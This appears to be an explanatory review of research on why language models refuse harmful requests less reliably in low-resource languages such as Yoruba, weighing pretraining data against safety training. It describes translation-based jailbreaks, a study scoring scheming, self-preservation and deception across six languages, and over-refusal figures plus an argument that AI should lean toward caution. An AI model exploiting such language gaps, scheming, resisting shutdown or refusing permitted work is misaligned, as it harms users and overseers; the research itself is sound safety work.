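# Languages as a natural experiment in how AI safety training generalizes with the amount of pretraining data

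## Languages as a test of how safety training spreads

Large language models learn from text, and the amount available varies greatly between languages. The web has an enormous amount of English, far less Hindi and very little Yoruba, although tens of millions of people in West Africa speak it. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they want the models to do so in every language their customers use. Comparing one model across languages is therefore a way to study how fast its abilities and its safe behaviour grow with the amount of text it was trained on.

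Suppose a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, how to poison a neighbour without getting caught, first in English, then in Hindi, then in Yoruba. The model and the meaning of the request stay the same, but the wording and the script change. The amount of training text in each language also differs, and so, probably, does the number of example refusals the developers included. The model will very likely decline in English and will probably decline in Hindi. In Yoruba it is more likely to produce an answer of some kind, though the answer may be muddled.

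In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Group | Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English and nine others | 87.9% |
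| Medium-resource | 0.1–1% | Hindi and six others | 78.9% |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Yoruba and five others | 43.9% |

These are averages over every language in a group and all three models, so the figure for Yoruba may be well above or below 43.9%. The drop also varies by model. Llama's refusals fall from 83.5% in the high group to 32.5% in the low one, and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 85.6% to 28.8%, while those of Google's Gemma-2-9B fall only from 94.5% to 70.3%. Refusals of harmless requests average just 9.8% in the low group. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label the responses. In a check against human labels, it more often mistook answers for refusals than the reverse, so the true rates are probably a little lower. All three models date from 2024 and have fewer than ten billion parameters, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of the best commercial systems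 in late 2026.

### Pretraining, safety training and transfer

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, across a large part of the public web, and learns grammar, facts and most of its skills. Nearly all the Yoruba text it trains on, if any, comes from this stage. Developers then tune the model in several much shorter stages, on a far smaller set of examples. Safety training is the part of this tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developers intend. Typically, people write good responses to sample requests, or rank several responses from best to worst, and an algorithm adjusts the model toward the responses they preferred.

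The table groups languages into resource tiers by how much digital text exists in them. Tier doesn't reliably reflect the number of speakers. For example, Dutch is in the high tier although fewer people speak it than Yoruba. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the history of who used computers and who had money for them. They note that only about 1,500 of some 7,000 living languages have data that is easy to obtain.

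Developers don't write refusals in all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so they rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes behaviour in another. For example, a model trained on refusals only in English might also refuse in Hindi. Incomplete transfer leaves a safety gap, which is a difference in how safely the same model responds to the same requests in English and in another language.

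### What an experiment with languages needs

To learn how Yoruba text affects safety, researchers would ideally train many copies of one model, differing only in the amount of Yoruba in their pretraining data, and send them all the same requests. Pretraining is expensive, so most researchers look instead for a natural experiment, a comparison in which circumstances, not the researcher, determine who or what receives more of a treatment. The standard example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two water companies served the same streets, one drawing from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage and the other from cleaner water upstream. People in households with the dirty water died of cholera at many times the rate of people in households with the cleaner water. Because the two companies' customers lived side by side, Snow could rule out most other explanations.

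With languages, unlike in Snow's case, the treatment comes in many different amounts. A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect (the response) against the amount of treatment (the dose). Its shape can show, for example, that a drug does nothing below some threshold or stops helping above one. Here the dose is the amount of pretraining data relevant to a given language, and the response is how the model behaves in that language. A researcher can draw one curve for capability and another for safety and see which rises at a smaller dose.

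The tier averages give a rough curve of how safety changes with the amount of text in a language. The cut-offs between tiers are a factor of ten apart. Refusal falls by 9 percentage points from the high tier to the medium tier and by 35 from the medium tier to the low tier, so most of the loss happens where text is scarcest. However, three averages are too few to determine the curve's shape, and the low tier has no lower limit, so a language with 0.09% of the archive counts the same as one with a hundredth of that.

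A curve like this means little unless we can measure how much pretraining text the model saw in each language. Developers rarely publish that breakdown, so Aziz and colleagues used Common Crawl instead. Even a published breakdown would be an imperfect measure. Peppin and colleagues point out that many supposedly monolingual web collections contain other languages, and that text in low-resource languages is often of poor quality. A page of garbled Yoruba adds to the count without teaching the model much, and text in other languages may teach it something about Yoruba.

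The response being measured also has to mean the same thing in every language, and a count of refusals alone doesn't meet that requirement. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) translated 400 openly harmful English requests into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers then judged whether the answers of six models were harmful and whether each model had understood the request. Models that refused up to 69% of the English requests refused as few as 0% of the Yoruba ones, largely because they had not understood them. Aya 101, which Cohere built to cover 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests.

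A model that answers a dangerous question with nonsense has neither refused nor done harm. Researchers therefore also report the unsafe compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. Failing to understand requests lowers this rate and can make a model look safer than it is. Even so, Anyanwu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. Their result also makes the table above harder to interpret, because an unknown share of the 56% of low-tier requests that were not refused probably received confused answers rather than help.

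Models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. On *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. Over-refusal needs to be counted separately because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless.

The hardest condition to meet is the absence of confounds, which are other causes of safe behaviour that rise and fall with the amount of pretraining text. Languages are not mixed together the way Snow's households were on the same streets. Where text is scarce, it may also cover fewer topics, and developers may have fewer people who can check a translation or notice a bad answer. Peppin and colleagues also report that ChatGPT needed more tokens, the units into which a model cuts text, to encode the same content in lower-resource scripts. Not every possible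 confound closely follows the amount of text, which helps to separate their effects. For example, Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Yoruba uses Latin letters. If script alone produced the safety gap, Hindi should do worse than Yoruba, but the amount of text predicts that Yoruba would do worse.

### The dose of safety training

The number of safety-training examples also varies by language, and developers control it directly. English has the most pretraining text and the most safety-training examples. According to Peppin and colleagues, the datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions are almost entirely in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined 24 top-ranked models with published reports from their makers. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five came with any account of multilingual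 safety training and testing.

When languages with less pretraining data, such as Yoruba, also get less safety training, either shortage could explain a safety gap in a single finished model. Comparing models only partly helps. Yong and colleagues reprint harmlessness scores from earlier work in which Google's PaLM-2 gets 89.7 in English, 83.0 in Hindi and 78.1 in Bengali. Vicuna, which academics made by tuning one of Meta's Llama models, gets 94.0, 36.8 and 18.4. The same Hindi and Bengali web text was available to everyone, but Vicuna's base model may have been trained on less of it than PaLM-2 was, or Vicuna's tuning may have included fewer languages, and we can't tell which from the scores.

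Even a small amount of safety training in a language could matter. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, added 40 multilingual examples to an English tuning set and found that the model followed instructions in other languages substantially better. They did not measure refusal. If refusal works the same way, a few dozen undisclosed safety examples in Hindi might explain part of Hindi's lead over Yoruba.

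Training a model on many languages is also not the same as giving it safety training in them. Aya 101 had an unsafe compliance rate of 60% in English, the highest of the six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested in that language. A small gap between English and Yoruba would not show that such a model is safe in Yoruba, since it had little safe behaviour in English to transfer.

### InstructGPT and the question of surprise

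Much of the theoretical interest in this subject comes from an observation OpenAI made in early 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which continued text fluently but often failed to do what a user asked. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers that the team used to tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, and who ranked competing outputs for another 33,000. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict such rankings, then produced InstructGPT by using reinforcement learning to push the language model toward outputs that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

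A language classifier labeled about 96% of the prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the real share might be 99% or higher. The classifier also found a few prompts in other languages, including Swahili and Malayalam, but none in Hindi or Yoruba. Yet InstructGPT followed instructions in languages other than English. When the team asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

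This evidence was thin. The team chose the example prompts by hand, did not count successes, and noticed that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages. The examples also showed only that instruction-following had carried over to French. Ouyang and colleagues let InstructGPT produce harmful content when a user asked for it, and OpenAI described reliable refusal as an open research problem. Refusal is nearly the opposite of following instructions, and it might transfer less well because the model must also recognize in French that the request is harmful.

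Ouyang and colleagues took the result as an encouraging sign that models "retain some alignment" on tasks where they get very little direct supervision. Jan Leike, one of the lead authors, later remarked that the team still did not know why it happened, and other people then disagreed about whether there was anything to explain. Some thought there wasn't, because GPT-3 could already read and write French and "follow the instruction" is a simple behaviour, so it would have been stranger for the model to learn a rule that applied only to English. Others replied that a model tuned on English instructions would surely fail to follow them in some encoding, perhaps a cipher, so there was still a need to explain what French and English share inside the network that the cipher lacks. One suggestion was that tuning mostly alters parts of the network that handle meaning regardless of language, though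 at the time this was a guess.

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) later found the effect again in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*. They tuned models on English alone and tested them on requests in other languages. The tuning carried over even when every stage of training was centred on English, but only if the tuning set was large enough and they chose the training settings with the other languages in mind.

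### Soares and Millidge on what generalizes further

InstructGPT's responses in French are relevant to the debate about whether good behaviour spreads to new situations as readily as skill does. The people who started that debate were thinking of much more powerful AI systems.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment (roughly, a system pursuing what its makers want). He expects that some AI system will eventually become competent far outside the conditions of its training, a moment he calls a "sharp left turn", and that its good behaviour will then turn out to be shallow. In his view, many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, and this pushes a system toward general competence.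 Nothing of similar strength pushes its goals toward those of its makers. A very capable system could have almost any goal, and a rule such as "let the operators shut you down" will tend to get in the way of that goal.

Soares relies on the example of evolution. Natural selection gave human ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to pass on their genes. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a related argument about present-day networks: training favours simple solutions, and this helps "acting smart" carry over to new cases more than it helps "acting aligned with human values".

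Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite, on the grounds that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof, for example, is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and most human troubles come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to achieve it, seldom from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Reward models also support the argument, since they work well even though they are often small additions to a large network. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, but a system that is unsure how to act has no such fallback. Finally, people write about their values constantly, so a model learns them largely as a by-product of pretraining. Millidge acknowledges that a system optimizing hard against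 a reward model may find its errors, and that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system, as opposed to having it learn what they are.

Both essays' arguments yield predictions about languages, though neither essay is about them. If Soares's asymmetry held, capabilities would transfer from English to Yoruba more readily than restraint. A model would be able to explain in decent Yoruba how to make a poison before it reliably refused to. The worst safety gaps would then appear at intermediate amounts of pretraining data, in languages a model knows well enough to help with harmful requests but not well enough to refuse them reliably. Adding text in a very scarce language would make the model less safe in that language at first, and safer only later.

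Millidge's argument implies that a model needs less Yoruba to recognize a harmful request than to answer it usefully. Harmful answers in Yoruba would then be mostly incompetent. A model that followed his advice would also err on the side of caution when unsure, so low-resource languages should show more over-refusal, as Punjabi did for the Mistral model. But the argument assumes ample text about human values, and there is little Yoruba text on any subject. It therefore depends on transfer: the model must apply values learned from English when it reads Yoruba. The argument also covers only judgement, and a model could judge a request correctly and still answer it.

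Soares would not accept any of this as a test of his main claim. He wrote in advance that he expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that he would not count this as much evidence against him. A small safety gap in Yoruba would therefore not change his forecast. A large gap would not confirm it either, since a model gains no new abilities when a user switches language. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), traces part of the disagreement to how closely people supervise the AI. The pessimistic argument concerns systems that keep discovering new ideas and options on their own, while the optimistic one fits systems that people keep correcting. A chatbot answering one translated request at a time is closer to the second. Languages can therefore test a modest version of the dispute, namely whether a model loses skill or restraint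 first when it has less pretraining data in a language.

There are three competing explanations for the safety gaps between languages. The first is that they depend on the amount of pretraining data. A model refuses reliably once it has been trained on enough text in a language to understand it well, and Yoruba lags because so little Yoruba text is available. The second is that safety training matters more, so a model can be nearly as safe in a language with modest amounts of text as it is in English if developers include that language in safety training, and unsafe in a language with plenty of text if they don't. The third is that comparing languages can't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because English, Hindi and Yoruba also differ in script, structure and what people write about in them.

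## The view that safety follows the amount of pretraining data

Most researchers who study safety gaps lean toward some version of the simplest explanation, that a model is safer in languages it saw more of in pretraining. A few thousand example refusals can't teach a model a language, so they can only teach it to refuse requests it already understands. A model that has read billions of English sentences recognizes a request for poison however the user words it, and needs little further training to learn to refuse it. A model that has read very little Hausa, a West African language with about 77 million speakers, understands the same request much less well. If this explanation is right, a model given the same safety examples in English and in Hausa should still end up much safer in English, which researchers can test.

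### GPT-4 in eighteen languages

Much of the case for this view comes from an experiment in the summer of 2023. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated a set of openly harmful requests into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They translated the answers back into English and used GPT-4 to sort them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers, which were nonsense or missed the point of the request.

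They report that 35% of the responses in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 1% in high-resource ones. GPT-4 gave a relevant response, meaning either a refusal or an answer on the topic, in about 80% of low-resource cases and nearly 100% of high-resource ones. The results for individual low-resource languages average slightly lower. The harmful rate ranges from 25% in Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, with an average of 30%, and the share of relevant responses ranges from 65% in Kamba to 82% in Armenian, with an average of 74%. The harmful rate is at most 2% in every high-resource language, including Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

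This harmful rate differs slightly from the unsafe compliance rate because Shen and colleagues left irrelevant answers out of the denominator. The gap is still very large when every request is counted. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 22% of all requests in low-resource languages, refused about 52% and gave irrelevant answers to the rest.

The harmful rates jump between two groups of languages but hardly follow the amount of text within either, which doesn't look much like a dose-response curve. Urdu has far more text online than Kamba, yet their harmful rates are 27% and 28%. Turkish has far less than Chinese, and both are at or near zero. A threshold in the amount of pretraining data would produce this pattern, but so would any other difference between the groups, such as OpenAI having included Turkish in its safety training but not Urdu.

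### The same safety examples in ten languages

To separate these possibilities, Shen and colleagues ran the safety training themselves. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, before it had any safety training. They trained it on HH-RLHF, a collection of English conversations from Anthropic in which people had marked the better of two responses. They translated the collection so that they had the same examples in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

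They then tuned the model on the good responses (supervised tuning) and applied reinforcement learning with a reward model, the same two steps OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. For comparison, they also tested Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own safety-trained version. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety examples were in.

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
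|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After supervised tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Supervised tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by about 10 in the low-resource ones. (The paper gives the first figure as 23, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.) Reinforcement learning then undid part of the gain in both groups, leaving the harmful rate in the low-resource languages only 2.4 points lower than before supervised tuning.

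Tuning on English alone halved the harmful rate in English, from 86% to 43%, but did not lower the average rate across low-resource languages. Tuning on Kamba alone did not lower the rate even in Kamba, where it was 74% before and 75% after. So a lack of safety examples in Kamba can't be the whole reason the model was unsafe in that language.

Shen and colleagues write that the gap "possibly" originates in pretraining. Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages, so the gap opened during safety training. But that training was balanced across languages, while the knowledge the model had from pretraining was not. On this account, pretraining data determines how much safety training can help, but does not make a model safe by itself. Llama 2 was pretrained on an enormous amount of English and still answered most of the harmful English requests it understood.

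This argument has several weak points. The low-resource examples came from a small translation model, which probably translates Kamba much worse than French. If the Kamba examples were garbled, the safety training was not really equal across languages. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their measurements and that they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

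They tested pretraining more directly by repeating the supervised tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had pretrained further on multilingual text, which they say included low-resource languages. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra pretraining seems to have helped slightly in both groups, but the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. The test would have supported their view better if the low-resource languages had improved more.

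The comparison between languages also depends on which requests are counted. Among the requests it understood, Llama 2 Chat refused less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. But it misunderstood so many low-resource requests, and gave irrelevant answers to them, that counting every request reverses the comparison. By that count, it gave harmful answers to about 32% of requests in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones.

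### Why a reward model that guesses would block training

Shen and colleagues traced the failure of reinforcement learning to the reward model. Given a good and a bad response to the same request, the reward model chose the good one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. Random guessing would score 50%. A technique for strengthening reward models raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

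Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) build their argument around this result in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning that draws on a review of 207 studies. They argue that scarce pretraining data leaves reward models at 49–50% accuracy in low-resource languages, and that safety training after pretraining is therefore "structurally ineffective" there.

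The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why such a reward model would be useless. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, with a constant β setting the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, every refusal scores one point higher than every harmful answer, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of refusing by e², or about 7.4, which raises the refusal rate from 20% to about 65%. Now suppose refusals and harmful answers have the same distribution of scores, as they would if the reward model scored at random. The multiplier is then 1, and the model refuses as often as before. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the training favours refusal. It can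 also do damage, since the model will drift toward whatever the reward model happens to score highly, such as longer answers.

The argument is sound within limits, but the 49–50% figure comes from only one reward model, which Shen and colleagues built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama and tested in five low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues say the figure holds for models of any size, which nobody has shown, though elsewhere they call for replication. They also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which tested a wide range of reward models in 23 languages besides English. Those models did better in languages with more data, but their average accuracy was well above chance in every language, ranging from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, scored between 81.9% and 85.2%. The benchmark includes no language with as little data as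 Hausa or Kamba, so it neither confirms nor refutes the figure.

Better support comes from *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which examined a newer reward model built on Llama 3.1. For a question about hotwiring cars, the model scored the safe response above the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with little digital text, it scored the unsafe response higher, at −2.45 against −3.64 for the safe one. Across a whole dataset, the scores of safe and unsafe responses were clearly separate in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo.

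Ghosal and colleagues then improved such scores without more pretraining by putting labelled examples, some from related languages with more data, into the reward model's prompt. This raised accuracy by 24% in Santali, another low-resource Indian language. So the reward model already had some of the ability required for the task, but did not use it without the examples.

A reward model that does no better than chance in a language also rules out only reinforcement learning in that language. Supervised tuning needs no reward model, and it accounted for the 10-point improvement in the low-resource languages. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning in English, where the reward model's scores are reliable, and rely on transfer to other languages. Llama 2 Chat's harmful rate in low-resource languages was 23 points below that of the untrained model, but we don't know Meta's language mix,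 so we can't say how much of the difference came from transfer.

Lucas and colleagues tried to find evidence for the bottleneck by testing 20 safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, on 50 English dialects. Dialects share most of their pretraining text with standard American English and need no translation, which removes some of the usual confounds. The best untuned classifier was right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% on average in the dialects. After tuning on dialect examples, the overall difference shrank to 0.2 points or less, but the share of harmful content that classifiers missed was still 5.6 to 6.4 points higher in six dialects.

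Lucas and colleagues think tuning can't close this remaining gap because pretraining gave the dialects too little weight. But tuning closed nearly all of the overall gap while pretraining stayed the same, which is closer to what their opponents would predict. Their paper also presents safety context distillation as its main example of a pretraining remedy, crediting it with reducing harm by 78–89%. But the Aya 101 developers, who reported that figure, applied the method while tuning a model that had already finished pretraining.

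Lucas and colleagues say they would be wrong if a reward model trained only on high-resource languages did equally well in low-resource ones, if reinforcement learning on translated data worked as well as the distillation method, or if changing how models split text into tokens closed the accuracy gap by itself.

### Scheming scores in six languages

If scarce data weakens safety training in general, it should affect more than refusals. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while pretending to be aligned. The study used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model tests another. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in scenarios lasting several turns, inventing tools and results as it went. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored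 each transcript from 1 to 10 for various kinds of bad behaviour. The scenarios were the same in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese.

Scores on an index of five behaviours averaged 34.2% higher in the last four languages than in English and Chinese. The difference is 0.7 points on the ten-point scale, and it is very uneven. The table shows the average of the published scores within each group.

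| Behaviour | English and Chinese | Other four languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | 1.00 | 2.85 | +185% |
| Emotional manipulation | 1.75 | 2.57 | +47% |
| Deception toward the user | 2.22 | 2.58 | +16% |
| Encouraging a user's delusion | 3.36 | 3.69 | +10% |
| Self-serving bias | 2.00 | 2.17 | +8% |
| All five | 2.07 | 2.77 | +34% |

Self-preservation accounts for about half of the gap, which falls from 34% to 18% without it. Arabic has the lowest possible self-preservation score, the same as English and Chinese. The averages for this behaviour are all multiples of 0.2, allowing for rounding, so they may come from as few as five scenarios. The last two behaviours in the table also differ noticeably from what most people mean by scheming.

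Truong and colleagues had to guess how much of Qwen3's pretraining data was in each language, because Alibaba has not published the mix. They based their estimates on reports about related models. One report, on Qwen3-Omni, puts Chinese and English at 80% of the training data, and another describes audio data for a speech recognizer. They couldn't rank the other four languages, so they treated them as one group. Spanish and Portuguese are classed as low-resource in this study but are on Shen and colleagues' high-resource list.

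The correlation therefore rests on six languages in two groups. Truong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.039 from a test that shuffles the 30 scores, one for each language and behaviour, as if they were independent. The scores are not independent, because five come from each language, so shuffling whole languages is more appropriate. English and Chinese have the two lowest averages, but there are only 15 ways to choose two languages out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 15. The resulting p-value of 0.067 is the smallest this design could have produced.

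The paper's wording has become more careful. Its abstract under the *Inversely Scales* title described a "clear correlation", with scores up to 39.7% higher in lower-resource languages. The later version, *LLM Scheming Inversely Correlates with Pretraining Language Coverage*, gives the average of 34.2%, specifies the five-behaviour index and describes the language coverage as estimated.

Even if the gap is real, pretraining data may not be the cause. Truong and colleagues note that Alibaba may also have concentrated its safety training on English and Chinese, and that translation may have changed the scenarios. Language instructors checked ten translations in Chinese and Spanish, but none in Arabic, Portuguese or Vietnamese. The content of the pretraining text could matter as well as the amount. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that documents about AI behaving well or badly shift a model's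 behaviour, and much writing about AI is in English.

### How consistent the pattern is

Individual studies like these are easy to criticize, so it matters whether many others agree. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,500 papers and narrowed them down to 50, partly by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet screen them. They report that these papers consistently find models less safe in low-resource languages. Most of the studies that discuss why safety training transfers poorly attribute it to uneven pretraining, and several call that the main bottleneck.

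The agreement that a gap exists is more convincing than the agreement about its cause. Still, Lemofouet and colleagues do not combine the results into an average effect or count how many studies found no gap. Many of the 50 papers propose remedies and take the problem as given. Lucas and colleagues, whose review overlaps with this one, point out that researchers are more likely to publish a large disparity than the absence of one. Both reviews rely heavily on Shen and colleagues' experiment to explain the cause, so they are not independent evidence for that explanation. Lemofouet and colleagues also list other causes, including a shortage of preference data written by native speakers and how models split words in some languages.

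A few studies report something closer to a gradient. In Aziz and colleagues' study of 23 languages, refusals fall from tier to tier. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark by Godwin Abuh Faruna, finds a similar ordering among West African languages that would all be in the lowest tier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Faruna notes that this order follows the estimated amount of training data. But the benchmark used only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests.

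Refusals are also a weaker sign of safety in Yoruba, where models often misunderstand requests. Across the six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested, those that refused more tended to comply unsafely less, but the correlation was weaker in Yoruba (−0.41) than in English (−0.84). When users asked for harmful instructions, refusals fell from 52% in English to 12% in Yoruba, but unsafe compliance also fell, from 27% to 12%. If pretraining data is what matters, then more of it reduces harm by helping safety training work, but also increases harm by making the model better at carrying out the requests it doesn't refuse.

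Recent models vary much more than the reviews suggest. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests ten of them in seven languages, with a tool they could call before answering. When the models answered without the tool, 2.0% of responses were harmful overall, but the rate for Google's Gemma-4-31B reached 24.5% in Igbo. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful answers without the tool in any language, although it gave some after using it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that some models refuse harmful requests less often in Indian languages than in English, while others refuse more often. This variation would be hard to explain by the amount of pretraining text alone, unless the models' pretraining data differs just as much.

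### What a handful of languages can show

Suppose that a researcher had a perfect measure of pretraining text for ten languages and found a correlation of 0.7 between text and safety. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to very strong. With six languages, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. Sending each model thousands more requests would make the measurement for each language more precise, but it wouldn't solve this problem because the number of languages would stay the same. Related languages also add less information than unrelated ones. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, share so much vocabulary and grammar that they are hardly two separate observations.

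Adjusting for other causes increases the uncertainty. A researcher who also adjusts for the amount of safety training, the script and the quality of translation has four variables to fit to ten languages, which leaves five degrees of freedom, or spare observations, for estimating the uncertainty. These variables also tend to rise and fall together. If pretraining text and safety-training examples have a correlation of 0.9 across languages, the margin of error on the effect of each is about 2.3 times as wide as if they were unrelated. Sorting languages into tiers hides this problem without removing it, because a comparison of two tiers can estimate the effect of only one variable.

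Languages that break the usual pattern are therefore more informative than another ten that follow it. Little text exists in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, so if safety depended only on the amount of text in a language, models should treat it much like Yoruba. Yet when Anyanwu and colleagues asked for harmful instructions in Pidgin, the six models refused 52% of the time and complied unsafely 27% of the time, the same rates as in English. Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so training on English text prepares a model for Pidgin as well. But the theory must then count both the text in a language and whatever the model can carry over from other languages, which is much harder to measure.

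## The view that safety training, not data abundance, makes the difference

Two large comparisons from 2026 suggest that models trained on much the same web text often differ in which languages they are unsafe in. Some are about equally safe in every language, some are much less safe outside English, and some are least safe in English, which has by far the most text. If the amount of text in a language decided how safe models are in it, these models should be unsafe in much the same languages. People who hold the second view attribute the differences to how each developer did its safety training.

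People who hold this view can accept that a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. They claim that current models understand most languages well enough, so the remaining safety gaps depend on which languages developers included in safety training and how good the examples were. If they are right, a developer could close most of a safety gap without finding more pretraining text in the language.

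### Separating the model from the language

A model may have a high unsafe compliance rate in Swahili because it is unsafe in general, because Swahili is hard for every model, or because a few requests changed meaning in translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats a student's chance of answering an exam question correctly as depending on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both together from many students' answers to many questions. In this study, the students are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

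The requests come from MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). It contains 315 English requests with human translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. They sent every request to every configuration ten times in each language and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to identify which of the 1.9 million responses were safe. Two human reviewers agreed with its classifications on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

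Their model gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The first inner bracket contains the terms for what makes the model safe, and the second those for what makes the request hard to handle safely.

| Symbol | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
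| θ | Robustness | How safe a model is in general, whatever the language |
| β | Prompt hardness | How hard a request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language difficulty | How much harder a language makes every request, for every model |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap | How much harder one request is in one language, beyond β and γ |
| δ | Model-by-language term | How much safer or less safe one model is in one language than its θ implies |
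| α | Discrimination | How sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so γ, τ and δ are all zero for it. If α is 1 and a model's robustness exceeds a request's hardness by 2, the model responds safely in English 88% of the time. If γ is 0.5 for Swahili and τ is 0.5 for this request in Swahili, the difference shrinks to 1 and the rate falls to 73%. If the developer had trained the model especially well in Swahili, δ might be 1, which would bring the rate back to 88%.

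γ and τ can't be estimated separately without added constraints, because a language in which every request is harder produces the same data as one in which each request happens to have its own gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests whose difficulty varied least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small unless there is strong evidence otherwise. They chose the 40 by a rule of thumb, which did worse than random choice in simulations where half the requests had become harder in translation and none had become easier. The main result doesn't depend on this choice, though, because the same result appears in the raw unsafe compliance rates.

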